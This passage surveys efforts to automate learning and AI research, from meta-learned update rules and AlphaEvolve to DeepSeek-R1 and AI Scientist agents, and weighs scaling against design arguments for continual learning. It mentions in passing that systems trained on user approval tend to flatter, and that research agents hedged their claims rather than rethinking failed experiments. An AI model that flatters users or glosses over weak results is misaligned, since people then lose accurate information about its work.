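The meta-gradient is easiest to understand with a single weight. Suppose an agent has one weight, w, which starts at 0, and its performance is −(w − 1)², which is highest at w = 1. The learning rule has one number, η, and raises w by η. After one update w equals η, so performance is −(η − 1)². If η is 0.2, performance is −0.64 and its slope with respect to η, the meta-gradient, is 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6. Because the slope is positive, a slightly larger η would have produced a better agent. Oh and colleagues do the same for all the weights of a network, over many updates and hundreds of agents at once.

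They ran the search on 57 Atari games and tested the resulting rule, unchanged, on two other collections of games. They also ran the search on all three collections together and tested both rules on further games, including NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The discovered rules equalled or beat the best human-designed ones on several of these benchmarks, and the search produced better rules as the researchers added more, and more varied, environments. Kirsch's transformers and Raventós's regression networks had depended similarly on the variety of their training tasks.

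Nobody wrote this learning rule, and some of what it uses was new. The researchers found that the predictions without assigned meanings carried information about large rewards coming soon and about how undecided the agent's later choices would be. This makes it possible to partly understand the rule, but no one can write it down as an equation.

People designed the search space, and finding a good one was probably the main advance. The form in which the meta-network expresses a learning rule has to be broad enough to include rules nobody has thought of, yet smooth enough that small steps lead from bad rules to good ones. A radically different idea of what reinforcement learning is would lie outside that space, and the search could not reach it until a person enlarged the space. The meta-gradient also follows a single line of small improvements, whereas a research community produces unrelated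 ideas. Finally, the search needs a score to maximise. Atari games come with one, but nobody knows how to write a good one for a chat assistant, and systems that learn from users' approval tend to flatter them.

### Kirsch's move to language models

Louis Kirsch, who led the scrambled-MNIST experiments, spent his doctorate trying to discover learning algorithms that work as widely as human-written ones. *Automating AI Research* (Kirsch, 2025) orders the methods by how much human-designed structure remains in the learner when it is given a new task. Gradient descent with a learned loss keeps a lot of this structure, while a plain transformer keeps almost none.

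Kirsch also tried to remove the designed outer loop. A network starts with random weights and can rewrite all of them as it runs. A simple program keeps the versions that appear and gives more running time to those that collect more reward. On a game with two buttons, one of which always gave a reward, the system found the right button after about 40 rewrites. Random changes with the same selection worked just as well there. On a harder task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the self-rewriting network improved faster than random changes did and eventually kept the pole up for about 100 steps. Kirsch notes that the system then settled on a fixed solution instead of continuing to improve. The experiment shows that, on toy problems at least, a system can learn without a hand-written rule for changing the weights, although people still chose the reward and the principle of selection.

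The dissertation's penultimate chapter turns to language models, and Kirsch's reason is again the search space. A network's weights can in principle encode any learning algorithm, but searching among them is slow, while a language model already has the concepts, notation and programming languages that researchers use. Kirsch had previously treated in-context learning as the thing to be discovered, but here it is the inner loop of an artificial researcher. The model proposes a hypothesis, writes code for an experiment, runs it, keeps the results in its context and uses them for the next proposal. It might eventually do this research on its own code or training.

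This is partly a designer of meta-learners admitting defeat, but Kirsch doesn't expect research ability to emerge by itself. He proposes first prompting existing models, then fine-tuning them on the records of research projects (code, meeting notes, experiment logs), and finally using reinforcement learning with rewards based on experimental results. The model's general abilities would come from pre-training on text, and developers would deliberately train it to do research. Kirsch acknowledges that when he wrote the chapter, this was a conceptual framework with some preliminary evidence.

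### A model that proposes and a test that selects

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines a language model with a conventional evolutionary search. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its two main parts, a generator and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores candidate programs. The user supplies a plain-language description of the problem, an initial program that solves it badly, and usually the evaluator. The language model then writes altered versions of some of the better programs found so far. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system compiles and scores these versions and adds only correct programs with top scores to its database of programs. It also keeps the programs varied, for instance by evolving separate groups in parallel, so that the search does not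 get stuck on the first decent idea.

Because the model was trained on human code, its edits often make sense, whereas random changes to a program nearly always break it. Each request resembles a few-shot prompt, since it contains earlier attempts that the model has to improve on. Over a long run, the system accumulates what it learns in the database, not in the weights.

Mathematicians and computer scientists have obtained many new results this way. Some are proofs that it is hard to find even approximate answers to certain problems, such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The output is also far easier to read than VeLO or the meta-network of Oh's group, because it is a program. People can test it and often prove things about it, even if they can't say why the model produced it.

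The user has to supply the evaluator, and writing it can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems. The experts spent many months working out which constraints they had left unstated and which scoring would lead the search to valid solutions. They discovered many of these constraints only when they saw the early results.

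### DeepSeek-R1 and longer reasoning

AlphaEvolve uses scores to select programs, without changing the language model. Developers can also use such scores to change the model itself. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, and in particular its experimental version, R1-Zero.

DeepSeek's researchers started from a pre-trained model and gave it problems in mathematics and programming whose answers a computer can check. They rewarded a correct final answer and a required layout, and nothing else. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, and training strengthens an answer according to

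(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer counts +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Over thousands of steps, the answers became much longer and the model began to recheck its work and try other approaches, although the designers had set no reward for length or checking. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

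How much of this did the training create? In 2025 Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek's base model already produced passages of self-checking before any reinforcement learning. They also traced part of the growth in length to the training formula, which spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over all its tokens and so is gentler on long wrong answers. Yue and colleagues compared several base models with versions that had gone through this kind of training. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but with hundreds of attempts the base models solved more problems. The probability of at least one success in k independent attempts is

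1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

so a model that solves a problem only 1% of the time will solve it at least once in 256 attempts with a probability of 92%. Training that turned this 1% into 90% would look like a new ability on an ordinary test, although the base model could already reach the answer. Researchers at Nvidia replied with longer training runs, after which their model solved some problems that the base model had missed on every attempt.

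The dispute isn't settled, and the answer may differ between models. On either view, a simple designed reward worked because pre-training had already given the model some ability for it to strengthen. If the base model had never got a problem right, every answer in the group would have earned the same reward, and the model would have had nothing to learn from.

### From scored tasks to whole papers

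The AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, covers the whole research process, from idea to written paper. Kirsch describes the first version, from 2024, as a proof of concept in which prompts lead a language model through the steps of the scientific method. So people specified the order of the work, and the model supplied the hypotheses, code and text. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that in 2025 Sakana entered three papers from the second version in the double-blind review of a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

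Kirgis and colleagues don't think acceptance is strong evidence of research ability. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process were repeated. Papers have also become easy to generate, so a developer could submit many and announce only the successes, though Sakana did disclose all three of its submissions. Workshops also have lower standards than main conferences. Another company, Intology, reported that a paper from its system Zochi was accepted to the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. People were involved in preparing the manuscript and answering the reviewers.

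Other projects avoid peer review by giving the agents a score to improve. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, which Wen and colleagues presented in 2026, work on training a stronger model with supervision from a weaker one. Alignment researchers use this as a stand-in for the future problem of people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Several agents work in parallel and are scored on how well the stronger model performs after training. Wen's group reported that the agents outperformed a human baseline of limited scope. Kirgis and colleagues class this project with AlphaEvolve as an automatically scored task. That seems fair, because people had already chosen the problem and decided what would count as progress. However, the agents had much more freedom in their methods than VeLO's search did, and they produce ordinary code.

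### The laboratories' own figures

By 2026 the largest developers were publishing measures of how much of their research AI does. In September Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads" had risen from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised this work. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings.

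In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines the term as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

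All of these figures come from companies with an interest in them, and outsiders can't check how anyone decided that a model "led" a piece of work. Kirgis and colleagues give an example of how loose such claims can be. In July OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but the 81-page document on the model's capabilities and safety does not mention it. The trend at Anthropic could still be real. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is hard to explain by generous ratings alone, unless the ratings also became more generous.

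### A test by the original authors

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test AI agents on research whose success could not be reduced to a number. They found two groups who had submitted papers to NeurIPS but not yet made them public, so the agents could not look up the answers on the web. They gave each paper's central question to an agent. One question was about the structure of the characters, or "personas", that language models adopt, and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training data. Each group then reviewed the agent's paper on its question as it would any conference submission.

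The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credit, additional credit for graphics processors, and full web access. They could also send drafts to AI reviewers. The researchers stepped in three times: to fix a fault in the surrounding software, to extend the deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable draft.

Both papers were clear rejections: one scored 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on tabular data, objected that the agent had tried a few signals inside the model without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed.

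Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. The reviewers also noticed that the agents' initial hypotheses resembled their own. The problems came later. The agent studying personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small experiments that could not have shown whether the ideas worked, and both finished with more than half of their credit for the model unspent.

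The agents' response to criticism is especially relevant to Kirsch's goal of making in-context learning the inner loop of research. Their own reviewing procedure went through about fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. Its reviews included many of the criticisms that human experts later made. The agents had these criticisms in text, but they added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of rethinking the experiments. Picking up a task from a prompt seems to be much easier than recognising from a week of results that one should start again. This is an interpretation, and Kirgis's co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgment, or had committed to a conclusion too early.

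The study is limited because it covers only two papers, the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they might have preferred their own way of answering the question. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software gave similar results, so a fault in the set-up is a less likely explanation. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some. They also point out that nobody knows how much AI progress depends on answering open-ended questions rather than improving a known metric. If most progress comes from improving known metrics, agents like these could speed it up considerably even if they still can't write a decent paper.

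Before the results came in, twelve of the collaborators made predictions after reading a full description of the set-up, but without the research questions. Their median estimate of the probability that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance was 30%, which was reasonable. But nine of the eleven who answered the engineering question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not resolve, which did not happen.

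### Research ability as a target

All the language-model systems in this section build on in-context learning, which emerged from next-token prediction. The OpenAI researchers who looked for it weren't trying to build a system that could do research. Research ability is now an explicit goal, and OpenAI has set a date for reaching it. Kirgis and colleagues list automatically scored benchmarks on which agents reproduce published studies, enter machine-learning competitions or improve the training of small models. They also cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code and the system keeps the versions that do well on programming tests.

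Any such score can also serve as a reward, as the checkable answers did for R1-Zero. Open-ended research has no such score yet. The AI reviewers in the shadow experiments might provide one, since they rejected papers that deserved rejection, but Kirgis and colleagues had no good papers by agents, so they couldn't test whether the reviewers would accept one. Developers don't publish how much of their training they already devote to research tasks. Still, if agents do learn to conduct research from start to finish, it will be because many people set out to make them do it, even if the agents' methods are learned in training and not written by anyone.

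## Arguments from this case to the future of automated learning and research

People are now deliberately trying to build AI systems that can do research. There is still disagreement about how much they will have to design and how much will come from making general systems larger. People have cited in-context learning as evidence in this debate since 2020.

### The scaling hypothesis

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), published the year GPT-3 appeared, the independent writer Gwern Branwen wrote that training on varied internet text was enough to produce meta-learning "despite GPT not being designed for meta-learning in any way". He counted this among the "blessings of scale". Researchers believed that abilities such as good generalisation required complicated architectures and clever algorithms, but in his view a simple network acquires them when it is very large and trains on enough data.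 The scaling hypothesis extends this to intelligence as a whole, which would need only simple units and learning rules, diverse experience, and far more computation than anyone could then afford.

Branwen also suggested a mechanism. A large network contains many possible sub-models, and training first finds the ones that memorise, because they are the simplest. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that an algorithm for addition would take up. But the web contains far more sums than that, so at some point the algorithm takes less space than memorising them. Similarly, if documents keep calling for slightly different procedures, a general way of picking up procedures eventually takes less space than storing each one separately. Branwen pointed to game-playing agents that got worse at other levels when trained on hundreds of levels, but began to generalise when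 trained on thousands. Raventós's and Kirsch's groups later found a similar shift as they added training tasks, which supports this part of the account, at least in small networks.

Branwen's account of the history has held up less well. He called GPT-3's meta-learning "unpredicted" and inferred that AI researchers had no coherent idea of how progress happens. He admitted that he was surprised too, having thought it might be hard to justify scaling beyond about 100 billion weights. He credited OpenAI with forecasting that the benefits of scale would continue, but those forecasts had also covered in-context learning.

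### What Sutton and Clune wanted people to build

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods exploiting growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, for example, programs that relied on massive search beat programs that relied on experts' understanding of the game. GPT-3 looks like a clear example of this lesson, and Branwen presented it as one.

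Sutton is much less enthusiastic about language models. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that they learn from "here's a situation, and here's what a person did", not by acting and seeing what happens. Patel suggested that imitation might still give a model a good starting point for learning from experience, because it would then get some answers right. Sutton disagreed. As Patel later summarised Sutton's position, a future kind of agent will learn as it goes, with no special training phase, and will make today's language models obsolete.

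Language models use enormous amounts of computation, as Sutton recommends, but they use it to learn from what people have written. Whether they count as a success for his lesson therefore depends on whether one stresses its case for using computation or its case against building in human knowledge. Anyone who cites both Sutton and GPT-3 in support of the same forecast has to address his view that this approach will be superseded.

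The evidence so far favours Patel on the narrower question of a starting point. DeepSeek's R1-Zero could learn from rewards because its pre-trained model already got some problems right. *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Patel, 2025) compares human text to fossil fuels, which civilisation needed on the way to renewable energy. If the comparison holds, Sutton could still be right in the long run.

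In 2019 the computer scientist Jeff Clune made a different proposal, that researchers build "AI-generating algorithms" to search for network architectures, learning algorithms and training environments together. People would specify far less by hand, but they would still have to write the search, decide what counts as success and build the generator of environments, so any emergence would happen within a designed process. The learning rule that Oh's group discovered is a later success of this general kind, and it depended on a well-designed search space. Clune's proposal therefore does not support the idea that deliberate efforts will lose out to general training.

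### The case for a human-written algorithm

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2021) argued that people will probably write the key learning algorithm for artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work) themselves. He was responding to the idea that developers will run an automated search that does most of the design work, as evolution did for the human brain, and produces an AGI whose way of learning nobody understands.

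Byrnes began by noting that engineers who wanted machines with flapping wings studied animals and aerodynamics rather than breeding machines over many generations. Likewise, people invented and programmed every learning algorithm that his readers were likely to have heard of. He thought this was because automated design suits algorithms that take little computation to run and are too complicated for a person to write. An image classifier, for example, can run thousands of times a second and has to capture what trucks look like from every side. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may need weeks on a supercomputer for a single run, and it rests on a few general principles that people can work out.

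Byrnes also expected a speed penalty for learned algorithms. If the learned algorithm needs to sort a list and the network can only multiply matrices, training may find a way to sort by multiplying matrices, but a programmer who knew the list had to be sorted would write something much faster. Neither Byrnes nor a commenter on his post had measurements, but Byrnes put the likely penalty at several orders of magnitude, while the commenter thought it would be far below a factor of ten because developers can choose an architecture that suits their hardware.

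Branwen replied that the post ignored the Bitter Lesson, Clune's programme and research on evolving better optimisers. As a counterexample he offered a 2021 search by Co-Reyes and colleagues, which had arrived at temporal-difference learning, a method that Sutton invented. This method keeps an estimate V of the future reward to expect from each situation. After moving from situation s to s′ and receiving reward r, it makes the update

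V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where α is the step size and γ, a number up to 1, discounts later rewards. The system can therefore learn from each step without waiting for the final outcome.

Byrnes answered that the search had supplied very little of the result. To run the best algorithm it found, he would first have to write, he guessed, thousands of lines of ordinary code, all based on existing knowledge of reinforcement learning. The search would then add a loss function containing, by his calculation, at most 104 bits of information, the equivalent of 13 characters of plain text. The researchers already knew that temporal-difference learning worked, and had deliberately made their search language able to express it. Byrnes didn't think this contradicted Sutton. He read the Bitter Lesson as advice against programming in facts, such as the value of a queen in chess, but not against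 writing learning algorithms, such as the transformer, which is also a human invention.

Byrnes was right about that example, but the track record he cites covers only algorithms that have names, and people mostly name the ones they write down. It leaves out the procedures that training produces inside a network unless somebody finds them, as Anthropic's researchers found induction heads. Another commenter made a similar argument. Byrnes had said that AGI should be able to read a book and then understand its subject better, and GPT-3 can read a 1,000-word article and then answer questions about it. If that isn't a learning algorithm, the commenter suggested, then perhaps Byrnes only counts algorithms that people understand, which would make his claim true by definition. Byrnes added a note granting that GPT-3's trained network is a learning algorithm in a sense, but he doubted that it was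 the right type to be enough for AGI by itself. He had also written that he knew of no state-of-the-art results from searches that design a learning algorithm from scratch, but the results from Oh's group weaken that point.

### How much design an outer loop can supply

Branwen and Byrnes agree on more than their exchange suggests, since both describe the outer loop as slow. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Branwen imagines running a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. The owner makes billions of decisions and gets one bit of information about all of them. Evolution gets similar feedback and is extremely wasteful, but it can produce a brain that learns much faster than evolution does. Byrnes replies that a slow outer loop yields few bits of information, so it can adjust a design but can't do most of the designing.

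Next-token prediction largely avoids this bottleneck because its inner loop is short. GPT-3's training data would fill its context window about 146 million times. Each window is one run of the inner loop, in which the model can pick up a pattern and use it, with feedback at every token. The search for VeLO got only one score from each complete training run. This difference probably helps explain why in-context learning could emerge from predicting text, while designed searches for learning algorithms needed so much human help.

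The case also suggests that slower kinds of learning will be harder to produce in the same way. Nobody can put a model through 146 million jobs that each last six months. A model trained on short lifetimes might still learn a method that carries over to long ones, but that needs its own evidence.

### Continual learning as a test

Continual learning is lasting learning from experience after initial training. Language models in ordinary use lack this ability, since developers freeze a model's weights before release and the model learns nothing from its conversations with users (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, 2026). Continual learning is a good test of the argument because people identified it as important before anyone knew whether scaling up models would produce it.

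Patel (2025) described the problem in a June essay, after spending perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast, for example by choosing clips or drafting essays with him. The models did learn within a session. Their suggestions improved after he rewrote a few bad paragraphs, but that understanding was gone by the end of the session. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing better instructions for the next one, and argued that no instructions would enable a beginner to play Charlie Parker. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work.

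In October, Patel considered whether this ability could arise the way in-context learning had. He wrote that the incentive to predict long sequences had produced in-context learning spontaneously, so if information could flow across stretches longer than the context window, models might learn to use it just as flexibly. One way to arrange this would be to give a model a tool for fine-tuning itself and use reinforcement learning to reward it for using the tool well. Patel added that researchers had found the naive version, fine-tuning a model on whatever it observes, doesn't work well.

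This plan is a mixture of design and emergence. In GPT-3, attention already carried information from one part of a document to another, and the loss already rewarded using it. Under ordinary training nothing carries lessons from one session to the next, so a person has to build that channel and choose the reward before training can discover how to use it. The reward is also thin. A task that simply succeeds or fails gives at most one bit of information, and Patel notes that it may take tens of thousands of tokens to get it. For a task with success probability p, the average information is

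−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit if p is one half but only 0.08 bits if the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts.

### Whether a fixed network can keep learning

Some researchers think no new channel is needed, because a model can keep notes. Others think a network with fixed weights can't learn anything deep enough, however many notes it has. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) gives the most detailed version of the second view.

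Byrnes asks readers to imagine a transformer trained to predict another network's moves as that network learns an Atari game from scratch over a million iterations. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights and have it imitate the whole learning process. The transformer would have to reproduce in its activations what the other network did by changing its weights a million times. Byrnes accepts that in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates. At one gradient step per layer, as in the toy transformers described earlier, GPT-3's 96 layers would perform at most 96 steps in a single pass.

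Byrnes makes the same point with a thought experiment in which developers remove all linear algebra from the training text, train a language model on the rest, and then put several textbooks on the subject into its context. He predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. Each layer of a transformer can use only what lower layers have computed, so a single pass allows a limited number of such steps. A human student who reads for a month changes her brain as she goes, so sentences that were once gibberish become easy.

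One commenter objected that the model can write down what it has understood. Those words then re-enter at the bottom layer, so the number of successive steps has no fixed limit. Reinforcement learning could also teach a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers. Byrnes answered that such notes are just more textbook material, which the model must make sense of again for every token it produces.

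The objection removes the strict limit on depth, but neither it nor Byrnes settles whether useful understanding can pass through a page of notes. As Byrnes says, nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. He also warns readers not to infer from his post that language models can't scale to superintelligence. He concludes that people will eventually write a real continual-learning algorithm, in code that changes the weights.

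### What developers have tried

The simplest method in use is a summary. When a conversation with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, grows too long, the model summarizes it and continues from the summary. Patel found that the model would often undo an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the summary had left out the reason for it. He expects such summaries to work worse outside programming, where less of the important information is already in text.

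Notes are getting more useful, however. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a 2026 post, compares how two models handled a stored note that was irrelevant to the current task. Kimi K2.5 always brought it up, while Claude ignored it. The post predicts that better memory and longer contexts will make this kind of learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027 without any new algorithm. That would be the closest parallel to GPT-3, since an existing ability would grow as models improve, though the post also expects developers to train for it.

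Other attempts change the weights. In February 2026 Sakana AI presented Doc-to-LoRA, which builds on an established technique for cheap fine-tuning called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Instead of changing every number in a weight matrix W, LoRA keeps W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has only 8 columns and A only 8 rows, together they hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Developers normally find B and A by gradient descent. Sakana instead trained a second network to produce both in one step. What a model would otherwise learn in context can then go into its weights without a separate fine-tuning run. A commenter on Byrnes's post called the results very promising. Byrnes liked the idea but didn't think it amounted to real continual learning, by which he means open-ended growth in understanding, where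 each new idea builds on the last. The method is also explicit meta-training, since Sakana trained one network to update another's weights.

Forecasts for continual learning as a whole vary widely, partly because people mean different things by it. A reader of the newsletter Interconnects observed that Patel means lasting changes to the weights, while the newsletter's discussion of "memory" is closer to in-context learning. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

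Two replies to Patel's June essay gave different reasons for expecting faster progress. One of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI development, put even odds on flexible learning by the end of 2028, because he expected AI programmers to speed up the research. In the scenario, developers fine-tune a model on new data every week and later every day, until a more elegant method replaces this. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that people learn on the job much as reinforcement learning works, mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. He thought current models were worse at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt, but that these were differences of degree and methods were improving on both. He also thought it very plausible that the better route would build on in-context learning.

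In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) moved towards the view that continual learning would develop gradually. He pointed out that GPT-3 didn't "solve" in-context learning and that there was still progress to make five years later. He expected companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning and that would be a real advance, but he thought reaching the human level would perhaps take another five to ten years.

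The test has no final result yet, but it already counts against one form of the argument, because by early 2026 several years of larger models had not brought lasting learning as a by-product, and developers were working on it directly. If notes are enough, continual learning will largely be an extension of in-context learning. If it requires changes to the weights, people will have designed at least the mechanism for making those changes. The history of GPT-3 gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other.

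### One case, picked because it succeeded

People talk about in-context learning because it worked, and this affects how much anyone can infer from it. Suppose researchers believe that 20 abilities require special methods. In one possible world, scale brings each of them with a probability of 10%, and in another with a probability of 90%. If someone picks one ability in advance and scale then brings it, that result is nine times as likely in the second world as in the first, which is strong evidence. But suppose people wait and then talk about whichever ability turned up. If the abilities are independent, the probability of at least one success in the first world is

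1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

and in the second it is almost exactly 1. A success is then only 1.14 times as likely in the second world, so it tells people almost nothing about which one they live in.

Most people who argue from GPT-3 are closer to the second situation, because they noticed in-context learning only after it appeared. Branwen adds many examples, including Go programs, a robot hand and image generators, but nearly all of them are successes too. OpenAI's researchers were closer to the first situation, because they had named the ability and predicted the direction of change. This is an awkward trade-off for the argument, since the documents that make in-context learning look less unplanned also make it better evidence for the power of scale.

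OpenAI's researchers had a specific reason to expect the ability, and early measurements to support it. Their success is a reason to trust similar forecasts with similar support. It is much weaker evidence about an ability that nobody has a specific reason to expect or early measurements to support.

Scale has not brought every capability. No version of GPT-3 could reverse the letters of a word. Long, careful reasoning came with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and Patel points out that although this idea sounds simple, OpenAI took two years to get from GPT-4 to o1. He also argues that if models were close to learning as people do, companies would not need to train so many separate skills into them beforehand. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".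 According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expects another age of research from 2026.

Defenders of scale can answer that a model may have failed only because it was too small. Sometimes that is true, as with WiC, a test that GPT-3 failed and the larger PaLM did not. But unless the hypothesis specifies a size, any failure can be blamed on too small a model, and the hypothesis can't be refuted. Branwen gave a size in at least one case, estimating from the graphs that models would solve WinoGrande, a test of common sense, by the time they reached 10 trillion weights, but the broader claim about intelligence includes no such figure.

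Scale and design also overlap in this case. People invented the transformer, collected text that was rich in demonstrations, and decided to pay for a model a hundred times larger than GPT-2. Small experiments show that in-context learning can fail to appear, or fade, when the data are different. By the time people scaled up the model, they had already made most of the choices that mattered, whether or not they knew which ones those were.

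### The version that survives

There is good evidence for the weaker claim that training can produce an ability without anyone intending it or writing the procedure. This can happen when the training data reward the ability in many different situations, the architecture can support it, and the model is large enough. A model with general training may even perform better than a specialised system whose designers have fixed too much of the method. People can also look for these conditions beforehand and make the ability more likely to emerge by creating them.

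This doesn't imply that automated research will emerge by itself, or that deliberate work on it will be outperformed. Short research tasks with a clear score meet the conditions fairly well, because a developer can generate many of them and reward success on each. A year-long project whose value other scientists recognise only later provides few examples and very little feedback. Skill at short tasks may carry over to such projects. If it doesn't, researchers will have to design a better source of feedback or a learner that needs less.
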